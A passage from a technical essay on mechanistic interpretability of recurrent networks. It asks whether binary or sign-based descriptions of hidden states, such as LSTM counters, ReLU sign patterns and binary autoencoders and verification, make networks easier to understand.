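The two sequences give the same signs, even though the scaled signs keep all of the first state's squared length and 99% of the second's. Keeping the scale would distinguish these two sequences, but only because there are so few possibilities. The second state's residual is exactly the second token at its own scale.

Open-loop replacement, which uses the signs only at the readout, wouldn't reveal the problem. The signs (+1, +1) correctly give "a" as the first output. The undisturbed network then subtracts $a$, which leaves (0.1, 0.1) or (0.1, −0.1), whose signs correctly give the second token. Closed-loop replacement at the end of the input would fail, because subtracting $a$ from (1, 1) leaves nothing to read.

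In a state with more units, the signs would retain traces of later tokens. If the token vectors have independent Gaussian entries and their scale is multiplied by 0.4 at each position, the second token reverses the sign left by the first in about 12% of units, or roughly 8 in a 64-unit state. In the same state, the ninth token would change any sign in only about one sequence in 80. The signs would therefore capture the start of the sequence well but almost nothing about its end.

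It's unclear how common such codes are outside this task. An onion representation gives access to its contents only in order or in reverse order, and Csordás and colleagues say they don't know whether it is useful in models trained on more complex real-world tasks. The networks learned it easily with 16-bit numbers, so it doesn't seem to need extreme precision.

### Counters in LSTM cells

An LSTM can also store information in a magnitude by counting up and down in its cell, as described earlier. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, trained ten-unit LSTMs to recognise strings of $n$ a's followed by $n$ b's. Plots of the cells showed that the networks used particular units for counting.

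Such a cell value has the same sign after three a's as after five, even though the two strings need different numbers of b's to complete them. Swapping the two values between runs should make the run that had read three a's accept after five b's. Weiss and colleagues didn't try this, but it would directly test whether the magnitude stores the count.

Tanh networks and GRUs lack the LSTM's unbounded cell, so they can count only over a limited range. To count, a GRU also has to hold its gates at precise intermediate values, which are harder to learn and maintain than the saturated values an LSTM uses.

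The networks were trained with $n$ up to 100. The LSTM stayed correct up to $n$ = 256, but from $n$ = 39 the GRU accepted strings with one extra b. On test strings with $n$ up to 200 and each count altered by at most two, the LSTM scored 100% and the GRU 87%.

The LSTM eventually failed because its gates weren't fully saturated. If each a adds 0.99 and each b subtracts 0.98, the error grows by 0.01 per pair and reaches half a count after 50 pairs. Unlike a saturated tanh unit, the cell doesn't correct such errors, because a forget gate near 1 preserves them along with the count.

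Later experiments cast doubt on how reliably LSTMs learn to count. Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) found in *Precision, Stability, and Generalization* that the counters tend to collapse. In an LSTM trained to recognise balanced brackets, a cell value moved steadily in one direction as opening brackets arrived, but the count collapsed when a closing bracket came. After that, the cell and the hidden state followed each other.

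The classifier receives only the hidden state $h$, where tanh squeezes large counts together. A count of 3 becomes 0.995 and a count of 4 becomes 0.9993. Above about 9, neighbouring counts become identical in 32-bit arithmetic. Dave and colleagues argue that training optimises this saturated hidden state for classification and does little to keep the cell stable. Saturation alone shouldn't prevent a network from detecting one b too many, though, because an accurate counter would end close to zero, where tanh is steep.

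They also showed that a network that counts badly can look accurate, depending on which incorrect strings are used. The table gives average accuracy for strings of $n$ a's, $n$ b's and $n$ c's. In the control, the recurrent weights stayed random and only the final classifier was trained.

| Incorrect strings | Fully trained LSTM | Random LSTM, trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 99.3% | 93.1% |
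| Correct strings with up to a quarter of the symbols edited | 90.2% | 78.6% |
| Near misses, such as one a too few and one b too many | 74.4% | 74.5% |

A network that never learned to count still scores 93% when the incorrect strings are random. When they are near misses, training the recurrent weights did not help on average, though the best of ten trained LSTMs reached 87.5%.

These results contradict those of Weiss and colleagues less directly than they seem to. The earlier tests also used near misses, and an LSTM scored 98.6% on the same three-letter language. But that LSTM was trained on strings up to $n$ = 50 and tested up to about $n$ = 150, a factor of three. Dave and colleagues trained on strings of at most 40 symbols, or $n$ = 13, and tested up to 500 symbols, or $n$ = 166. LSTMs can evidently learn a counter that works somewhat beyond the training range, but good classification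 alone doesn't show that a particular LSTM has learned one.

### Discrete output from continuous orbits

A network's outputs can look as if they came from a machine with a few discrete states even when its hidden state has no such states. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) studied this by training ReLU networks to produce sequences with the same statistics as those generated by hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model jumps at random between a few hidden states, each with its own probabilities for the visible symbols. The networks received only random noise as input.

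Without noise, the trained network's state always settled at the same point. The network therefore had no separate stable resting point for each hidden state, unlike a latch, which has one for each value of its bit. With noise, the state moved around closed orbits whose size grew in proportion to the variance of the noise.

In the simplest case, a model with two hidden states, the orbit has two slow regions, each favouring a different output. The researchers divided the orbit into zones by the average number of steps before the favoured output changes.

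| Zone | Steps until the favoured output changes | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Slow region | more than 8 | the state lingers, and noise decides where it drifts |
| Kick zone | 2 to 8 | small pushes can start a switch |
| Transition | fewer than 2 | the state moves almost deterministically to the other slow region |

Six units, in two groups of three, start the switches. The pre-activations of these "kick neurons" are strongly negative in the slow regions, so their ReLU outputs are zero. They are near zero in the kick zones and become positive during transitions. Two larger populations accumulate noise and drive the kick neurons. When Torre and colleagues silenced the kick neurons, or cut the noise to the units that drive them, the state stayed trapped in its slow region. Doubling either one made the state overshoot the other region. The same interventions on unrelated units left the switching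 intact.

The on/off pattern of the kick neurons is a good sign description of one thing, whether a switch is under way. It can't show how close the next switch is, because all six units are off in a slow region however much noise has accumulated. That amount is a magnitude, and later steps depend on it. As in Kolen's examples, the switches would look random to someone who recorded only these signs. (This is an inference, since the researchers didn't test sign descriptions.)

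Counting slow regions would also give the wrong number of hidden states. Adding intermediate states to a chain produced no new slow regions in the networks, which captured the finer differences in output through the angle between the readout and the orbit.

It's less certain that the networks reproduce the process in every respect. In a hidden Markov model, the chance of leaving a state doesn't depend on how long the model has been in it. Noise that accumulates gradually should make switching more regular than that, and Torre and colleagues describe the switching as quasi-periodic. They compared the networks with the models on overall symbol frequencies, transitions between successive symbols, how often the output changed, and the distance between matched sequences. None of these directly measures how long each stay in a state lasts.

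### Signs that select a linear map

In ReLU networks, signs and magnitudes have a clear division of labour. Let $D$ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit whose pre-activation is positive and a 0 for every other unit. The update of a network without biases is then

$$h' = D\,(W h + U x).$$

If zero counts as negative, the signs of $h'$ are exactly the pattern in $D$. Once the pattern is fixed, the new state is a linear function of the old state and the input, and fixing the pattern at every step makes the whole computation linear. The signs therefore determine which linear map the network applies to the magnitudes.

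The second-largest-number networks in ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of models published by the Alignment Research Center, make this concrete. For sequences of two numbers, the task is just to find the position of the smaller one. ARC gives a two-unit network that does this perfectly, with

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

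After the network reads $x_0$ and $x_1$, its first unit holds $\max(0, x_1 - x_0)$ and its second holds $\max(0, x_0 - x_1)$. The readout selects the first position if the first unit is active and the second if the second unit is.

| First number | State | Second number | Final state | Position of the smaller number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (3, 0) | 2 | (0, 1) | second |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | (1, 0) | first |

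After the first number, the two states have the same signs. The same second number then leads to different signs and different answers, so the signs aren't an exact description of the network. The final signs do determine the answer, and the final magnitudes affect only the network's confidence. Doubling both inputs in the second row leaves the answer unchanged but raises its probability from 88% to 98%.

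A larger network in the collection has 16 units and 432 parameters, reads ten numbers, and is right 95.3% of the time. After rescaling its units, ARC found that two of them, numbered 2 and 4, together keep track of the largest number so far. In an idealised version of this pair, the updates are

$$h_2' = \max(0,\, h_2 + h_4), \qquad h_4' = \max(0,\, x - h_2 - h_4).$$

| Input | Unit 2: previous maximum | Unit 4: increase in the maximum |
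|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 0 |

The sign of unit 4 is simple to interpret because the unit is active only when the newest number is a new maximum and above zero. Unit 2 stays active once it has stored a positive number, so its sign soon stops changing, and later comparisons depend on its magnitude. Another unit uses units 2 and 4 to compute how far the newest number falls below the maximum.

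ReLU counters show the same limitation. Weiss and colleagues explain that two ReLU units can count without limit if one counts the a's, the other counts the b's, and a classifier compares the totals. After the first b, both units stay active, so the sign vector no longer changes. The difference between their magnitudes holds all the information about the count.

A network can be hard to explain even though each on/off pattern fixes a linear map. Sixteen units over ten steps have 160 on/off values, and the number of linear pieces can grow exponentially with the number of steps. ARC could check the pieces of the two-unit trained network almost one by one, and this analysis predicted its error rate of about 1 in 13,000. That approach is impractical for the 16-unit network. The researchers identified what five of its units approximately compute, but most of the other eleven have denser connections,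 and the network still lacked a full explanation. The largest model they believed they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters.

### How much a graded unit can hold

Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016), in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured how much of an input a hidden state can retain. They gave networks a random vector of 64 numbers and trained them to reproduce it some steps later. Networks with at least 64 units per layer did so almost perfectly, while smaller ones made errors. The error depended on the number of units in the same way for every architecture and depth they tried, including plain recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs. The networks could therefore store about one real number of input history per hidden unit.

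A one-bit unit can hold much less. If the 64 numbers are independent Gaussians, information theory implies that no 64-bit code can bring the average squared error below a quarter of their variance. Reducing the typical error to 1% of the standard deviation would take at least 6.6 bits per number. A real number can therefore carry several times as much information as a sign, though not an unlimited amount.

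This capacity is an upper limit on what the magnitudes could store, and ordinary tasks may need far less. Collins and colleagues concluded that memory for inputs wasn't the practical bottleneck. When they trained networks to predict the next character of Wikipedia text, architectures with equal numbers of parameters performed almost equally well despite having different numbers of units.

A network may use magnitudes even when its task needs little memory. The repeat task has about $2 \times 10^{13}$ possible sequences of up to nine tokens, so identifying one takes 44 bits. The smallest GRU had 48 units, whose signs could have given every sequence its own pattern, but training still produced a code that depends on scale.

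## Whether binary states are easier to understand

The case for binarising a hidden state rests on three claims. The first is that with one-bit units, every transition is an explicit Boolean rule, meaning a rule over true and false values. The second is that a computer can check such rules exactly, and the third is that people can understand what a computer can check exactly. The first claim holds almost by definition, and the second holds, but with a drawback. Interpretability depends on the third, which has the least support.

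Almost all the direct evidence comes from feedforward networks and transformers, so it applies to recurrent hidden states only by analogy.

### One unit as a count

A unit whose weights are all plus or minus one, and whose inputs are bits, does nothing but count. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, write such a unit as

$$y \leftrightarrow \sum_i w_i x_i + b \ge 0,$$

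where the output $y$ and the inputs $x_i$ are 0 or 1. If you negate every input that has a weight of −1, the condition becomes "at least $k$ of these $n$ statements are true", where $k$ is the number of negative weights minus $b$. A unit that turns on when $x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - 1 \ge 0$, for example, needs at least two of "$x_1$", "not $x_2$" and "$x_3$". In a recurrent network, the list would contain the bits of the old state and of the new input.

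The rule is easy to read with three inputs. With 128, a rule such as "at least 64 of these 128 statements are true" is still short, but about $2.4 \times 10^{37}$ minimal combinations satisfy it, and a plain list of alternatives would have to include them all. Solvers avoid the list by adding helper variables, but Yang and colleagues note that the formula for a few hundred units can still reach millions of variables and clauses. If the weights are real numbers, the count becomes a weighted vote, which is even harder to put into words.

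Binary and tanh networks both update their states by an explicit formula. With one-bit units and whole-number weights, the formula can also be computed without rounding errors and written in a form that logic solvers accept.

### What exact checking costs

A typical check is whether any small change to an input would change a classifier's answer. Goyal and Dutta (2026), in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, prove that a simpler problem, deciding whether any binary input at all produces a given output, is NP-complete. This means that no known method solves it quickly for every network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

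Their proof builds logic puzzles out of sign units. With +1 for true and −1 for false, $\mathrm{sign}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + 2)$ is −1 only if all three inputs are false, so it computes "or". For $m$ inputs, $\mathrm{sign}(\sum_i x_i - (m-1))$ is +1 only if all of them are true, so it computes "and". Giving an input a weight of −1 negates it. These units can express any puzzle of this type, so a simple question about a whole network can be very hard to answer even when every rule in the network is explicit.

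Binary units make some questions easy to answer. Suppose a patch of one uniform colour covers part of an image. Goyal and Dutta show that each first-layer unit switches at most once as the colour varies from dark to light. With $N$ first-layer units there are at most $N + 1$ ranges of colour, and the network's output can't change within a range, so testing one colour from each range covers every colour. This shortcut wouldn't work with a tanh layer, which would respond to every slight change of colour.

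How quickly a binary network can be verified depends heavily on how it is prepared for the solver. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, verified binary image classifiers between 338 and 2,440 times faster than a leading exact method verified real-valued networks of the same architecture. Binary networks had previously been harder to verify than real-valued ones. Part of the gain came from a solver that handles counts directly, and part from training that spread zero weights evenly across layers and kept the counts small. Spreading the zeros evenly was enough to make verification between a hundred and a hundred thousand times faster than with an earlier way of setting weights to zero. Much of the speedup is therefore due to sparsity rather than to binary values themselves.

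Yang and colleagues had their solver write out a proof that a separate program could check. Their benchmark has 960 problems. No permitted change fools the classifier in 125 of them, and the solver produced a checked proof for 124 of those within the time limit. It could also estimate how many permitted changes fool a classifier, and it produced a checked certificate for this estimate in 827 of the 960 problems. The estimate has at least an 80% probability of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true number. Checking the proofs also exposed a bug in the solver. Tools for real-valued networks handle much larger models, but they have repeatedly given wrong results in the field's annual competitions.

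Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, found that the natural integer programming formulation is also often hard to solve. Their improvements let them verify networks against larger changes to the input in a limited time.

All these networks are feedforward. One can check a recurrent network over a fixed number of steps by copying it once per step, but copying 128 units for 100 steps produces 12,800 units, and Yang and colleagues describe Jia and Rinard's solver as scaling to thousands of units.

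Strings of every length are a bigger problem, because a network can take extremely long to reach the state that matters. The two-unit parity network from earlier extends to a binary counter. Let $d$ be one digit of the count and $d_1, \dots, d_k$ the digits below it. The digit has two threshold units, with

$$u' = 1 \text{ if } k d + \sum_j d_j \ge k, \qquad v' = 1 \text{ if } d + \sum_j d_j \ge k + 1,$$

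and both are 0 otherwise. The new digit is $u' - v'$, which flips exactly when all the lower digits are 1. A network of 128 units can hold 64 such digits. Starting from zero, it could give the same output for about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ steps and then change it, long after any test had ended.

A large number of states doesn't by itself make a network hard to understand. If the network is a counter, for example, anyone who knows this understands it completely and can say exactly when its output will change.

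### Discrete and still opaque

A network can also have very few states in use and be hard to read. Suppose 128 one-bit units have to remember seven yes/no facts, $m_1$ to $m_7$, each written as plus or minus one. Each unit takes a majority vote over the seven facts after reversing some of them:

$$s_i = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{7} c_{ik}\, m_k\Big).$$

$c_{ik}$ is −1 if unit $i$ reverses fact $k$ and +1 if it doesn't. There are $2^7 = 128$ ways to choose which facts to reverse, and each unit uses a different one. If the weight between units $i$ and $j$ is $\sum_k c_{ik} c_{jk}$ and the network receives no input, its state never changes.

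It has $2^{128}$, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, possible states, of which it uses 128. Every bit is exact and every transition is a known rule. But if the facts are independent and equally likely to be true or false, any one unit matches any one fact either 66% or 34% of the time, so no unit stands for a fact. Flipping a unit before the readout isn't informative either, because each fact sits in a sum over all the units,

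$$\sum_i c_{ik}\, s_i = 40\, m_k,$$

and it takes 20 flips to bring that sum to zero.

To understand this network, a researcher has to find seven directions in a 128-dimensional space, just as in a network with real-valued states. A logic tool given the 128 states that occur could rewrite the machine with seven bits. But there are about $4 \times 10^{215}$ ways to give 128 states different seven-bit labels, and in very few of them each bit represents one of the original facts.

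The seven-fact network is invented, but ordinary training also produces overlapping codes for Boolean tasks. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained small feedforward networks, mostly with one hidden layer of ReLU units, to evaluate Boolean formulas. To compute "$x_3$ and $x_6$", for example, such a network can feed both inputs to several units that each compute roughly $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 + x_6 - 1)$. That group of units is the code for this part of the formula. Codes for different parts share units, so a single unit takes part in several computations and is hard to interpret without knowing the codes.

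Adler and colleagues recovered the codes from the signs of the weights and biases, without recording any activations, and explained several of the small networks completely. This is encouraging for describing networks by their signs. However, they took the signs of the parameters, not of the activations, which stayed real-valued, and they understood the networks by finding the codes.

### Simplifying the logic

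The 2022 forum proposal for recurrent language models with sparse, three-valued weights relies on sparsity to avoid such tangled codes. It would replace the sums and the tanh with digital adders and comparators. The proposer suspected that, after logic simplification, a sufficiently sparse graph would split into modules that people could study separately, applying solvers to the interesting ones, but admitted having no solid argument for this.

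One commenter objected that a coarser network would need many more units to stay competitive and would be no easier to interpret. The commenter's reason was superposition, in which networks store more features than they have units by letting the features overlap. Coarse values make overlapping features interfere more. The proposer replied that the number of logic gates left after simplification matters, not the number of weights at the start. Another commenter guessed that the network might need 10,000 times as many weights but saw this as a possible strength, because each part would do less and be easier to label. Nobody in the discussion had measurements to test these claims.

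Each recurrent weight in the seven-fact network is a sum of seven terms, each +1 or −1. Such a sum can't be zero, so every unit connects to every other. The plan won't split a network like this into modules unless someone first finds a better code for its state.

One programmer has tried something close to the proposal on small tasks. The recurrent networks used a custom activation function that favours outputs of −1 and 1 and lets a single unit compute functions such as exclusive-or. A penalty pushed weights towards zero, and pruning removed more than 90% of them in most of the networks. The programmer then drew each remaining network as a graph.

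One network learned to output −1, −1, 1 over and over. The programmer expected a ring of three units passing a value around, but training found a solution with two:

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output | Next unit 1 | Next unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | −1 | false | false |
| false | false | −1 | true | true |
| true | true | 1 | true | false |

In one binarised network, unit 1 becomes true if the two units agree, unit 2 becomes the opposite of unit 1, and the output is the current value of unit 2. The case for binarising is that it can produce short rules like this one, which anyone can verify by hand and which the person who trained the network hadn't thought of.

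Harder tasks went less well. To check whether brackets balance, a network stored the nesting depth in a graded value that moved by 0.04 with each bracket, so it was using magnitudes again. In another task, the network had to apply one of four logic gates to two inputs, with a third input switching between the gates. The programmer could identify the units that kept track of the gate, some of which used three levels instead of two, but couldn't explain how the rest of the graph produced the answer. So in this project, sparse graphs and nearly binary values weren't enough to make the network fully understandable, even for a task that takes about a dozen lines of code to describe. A network meant to imitate a miniature processor never learned its task.

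### Binary features of a language model

The best-measured comparison of binary and graded codes comes from transformers. A sparse autoencoder describes a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Many of these features have a clear meaning only when strongly active. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) therefore restricts each feature to 0 or 1. Most of its experiments use transcoders, a variant that predicts a layer's output from its input.

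A language model described each feature from examples, then used that description to predict where the feature would be active. In the "fuzzing" version, the model judges a highlighted token, and in the "detection" version, it judges a whole passage. Each feature's score is the F1 of these predictions, which combines false alarms and misses and is 1 for perfect prediction.

On SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, binary features scored at least as well as graded ones in every layer tested. But the binary transcoder distorted the model's predictions more when it replaced the original layer, and more of its features were active very often. The most frequent was active on over half of all tokens, while no graded feature was active on more than 10%. These frequent features tended to be uninterpretable. When Quirke and colleagues weighted each score by how often the feature was active, the binary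 features lost their advantage and often scored lower.

Weighting features by how often they are active can change the average score a lot. Suppose 99 features score 0.9 and are each active on 0.1% of tokens, while one scores 0.5 and is active on half of them. The plain average is 0.90, but the weighted average is 0.57, because most activations come from the less well explained feature.

Quirke and colleagues conclude that they can't recommend binary coders for most purposes. They suspect that the information once carried by weak activations had moved into the frequent features. Their results for a larger model, SmolLM2-1.7B, don't fit this conclusion well:

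| F1 score, SmolLM2-1.7B | Binary | Graded |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, plain average | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Fuzzing, weighted by frequency | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, plain average | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Detection, weighted by frequency | 0.702 | 0.670 |

Here the binary features still score higher after weighting. The table comes from a single training run, while the smaller model's results average three, so the evidence for a reversal in the smaller model is stronger than the evidence against one here. The graded coder's two detection scores are identical, which may be a copying error. It is still unclear whether weighting by frequency cancels the advantage of binary features in larger models.

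High scores can also be misleading. One binary feature with perfect scores seemed to mean "searching", but on inspection it was inactive at several uses of "search". The scoring missed these cases because its negative examples were random passages.

Another test measured how well a few features could identify a given concept. According to the paper's text, binary coders did worse than graded ones before fine-tuning and better after it. But according to its table, they did worse in the first of the four layers and better in the other three, both before and after fine-tuning. In layer 9 before fine-tuning, for example, they scored 66.9 against 60.3.

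In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a binary coder with a penalty on features that were active often or in step with each other. No very frequent features appeared, so binarising doesn't have to produce many of them.

In layer 11 of the language model Llama 3.2-1B, the new binary coder produced 5,464 active features, while the "top-k" autoencoder, a standard graded one, produced 3,417. But the binary coder's average interpretability score, the share of held-out activations that fit a feature's description, was 0.360, compared with 0.440 for the top-k autoencoder. The pattern was similar in three of the other four layers tested. In the remaining layer, the top-k autoencoder had more features and a slightly higher score. Cho and colleagues attribute the binary coder's lower average to complex features that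 are hard to put into words. They report that once they drop some low-scoring features, the binary coder has the best average score and still has the most features.

They also tried combining several bits into one feature with more levels:

| Bits per feature | Reconstruction error | Active features | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0110 | 5,464 | 0.360 |
| 2 | 0.0077 | 4,195 | 0.371 |
| 3 | 0.0070 | 3,023 | 0.391 |
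| 4 | 0.0066 | 2,841 | 0.376 |

With more levels, fewer features described the activations more accurately and were, if anything, slightly easier to interpret. Cho and colleagues suggest that a continuous attribute, such as a colour, has to be split across several binary features. A reader would then have to recombine those features to recover the attribute. Some of the extra features in the binary code may therefore result from this splitting and not represent additional concepts.

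Neither coder closely resembles a one-bit hidden state. Each has many more features than the layer it describes, and training keeps most of them off at any moment, whereas every unit in a sign vector is always +1 or −1. A unit that is positive half the time is closer in frequency to the features that Quirke and colleagues found hardest to interpret than to the rarely active ones that were easier to interpret.

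### Binary weights, binary activations or both

If binary activations made a network's internal code simpler, short rules should predict its units more accurately. *CRISP* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares two types of feedforward image classifier. Both have binary weights and 256 units in the last hidden layer, but one uses ReLU activations and the other uses binary activations.

For each of these units, the researchers trained a Tsetlin machine to predict the unit's sign on each image from the pixels. A Tsetlin machine learns rules of the form "this pixel is bright and that one is dark" and combines their outputs by voting. Fidelity is the share of signs the machine predicts correctly on new images.

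| Images | Accuracy, binary weights only | Accuracy, fully binary | Fidelity, binary weights only | Fidelity, fully binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.7% | 99.0% | 86.0% | 84.3% |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 98.9% | 96.9% | 74.6% | 73.7% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 94.2% | 87.8% | 83.9% | 85.1% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.0% | 73.1% | 67.8% | 73.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 91.1% | 65.4% | 71.5% | 71.0% |

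Full binarisation cost up to 26 points of accuracy and didn't consistently make the units easier to predict. Fidelity rose clearly only on SVHN, and there it was about as high as one would get by always guessing each unit's more common sign. (On average over the datasets, that guess is right 65% of the time.)

Chan and colleagues then passed three versions of the last hidden layer through the rest of the fully binary network. On MNIST, the original real-valued pre-activations and their signs both gave 98.98% accuracy, while the signs predicted by the rules gave 84.68%. On KMNIST, the predicted signs lowered accuracy from 96.93% to 58.80%. Taking signs doesn't change accuracy because the output layer takes the signs of its inputs anyway. Accuracy drops because the rules predict some signs incorrectly, about 40 of the 256 on a typical MNIST image (84.3% fidelity) and about 67 on a typical KMNIST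 image (73.7% fidelity).

These networks are a real example of the hard case. Their bits are exact and the output layer uses them well, but nobody has found short, accurate rules for them. Better rules may exist. Each Tsetlin machine had only 50 rules and five passes through the data, and fidelity reached about 87% on SVHN and 92% on CIFAR-10 in separate runs that reduced each pixel value to one bit. Every result comes from a single training run.

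*Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (Li, 2024) tests whether discrete parts push training towards a discrete algorithm. The task is addition modulo 113, where the answer wraps around to 0 after 112. The obvious discrete solution is to add the numbers and subtract 113 if the sum is 113 or more. Full-precision transformers tend to learn the "clock" algorithm instead. It turns each number into an angle, as on a dial with 113 positions, adds the angles, and scores every possible answer by how well it fits the total. The algorithm therefore needs no separate step for wrapping around.

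Li trained one-layer transformers with binary or three-valued weights, except in the first and last layers, where training with such weights failed. These models also seemed to use angles. A few frequencies dominated the embedding (the numerical code for each input), as in the full-precision model, but with much more noise, especially in the binary version. Li judged these models less interpretable than the full-precision one and took this as evidence against the idea that binary and three-valued networks are easier to read.

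The experiment made the weights binary but left the activations real-valued, and it didn't determine exactly which algorithm the networks had learned. "Similar to the full-precision model" is a loose standard. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews work in which changing the training settings was enough to make full-precision networks learn different mechanisms for the same task.

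Li also argues that a binary network is unlikely to learn a better algorithm than a full-precision one, because a full-precision network can copy any binary network. But what a network can represent doesn't determine what training finds. Oliva and Lago-Fernández added noise to tanh networks, which didn't expand what the networks could represent but led training to solutions that are much easier to understand.

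### A binary model and a binary description

Suppose someone trains a one-bit network to imitate a tanh network that is in use. A solver may then prove that the one-bit network never accepts a certain kind of string. The proof is exact, but it applies only to the one-bit network. Even if the two networks agree on 99.9% of test strings, the tanh network may accept forbidden strings among the other 0.1%, and an attacker would look for those.

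A binary description, such as a table that predicts the tanh network's next signs from its current ones, has the opposite problem. It describes the network in use, but it will usually be wrong some of the time. The binary coders of Quirke and colleagues are also descriptions of this kind. When a coder replaces a layer of the language model, the rise in the model's prediction loss measures what the description leaves out. A high interpretability score for the coder's features doesn't reduce that rise.

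We can make exact statements about the network in use by using the one-bit network itself and accepting its lower accuracy, or by proving that the continuous network always follows its sign table. The margin condition allows such a proof for saturated tanh networks. But either approach would work equally well for the seven-fact network, whose transitions are exact and whose individual units still reveal almost nothing about what it remembers.
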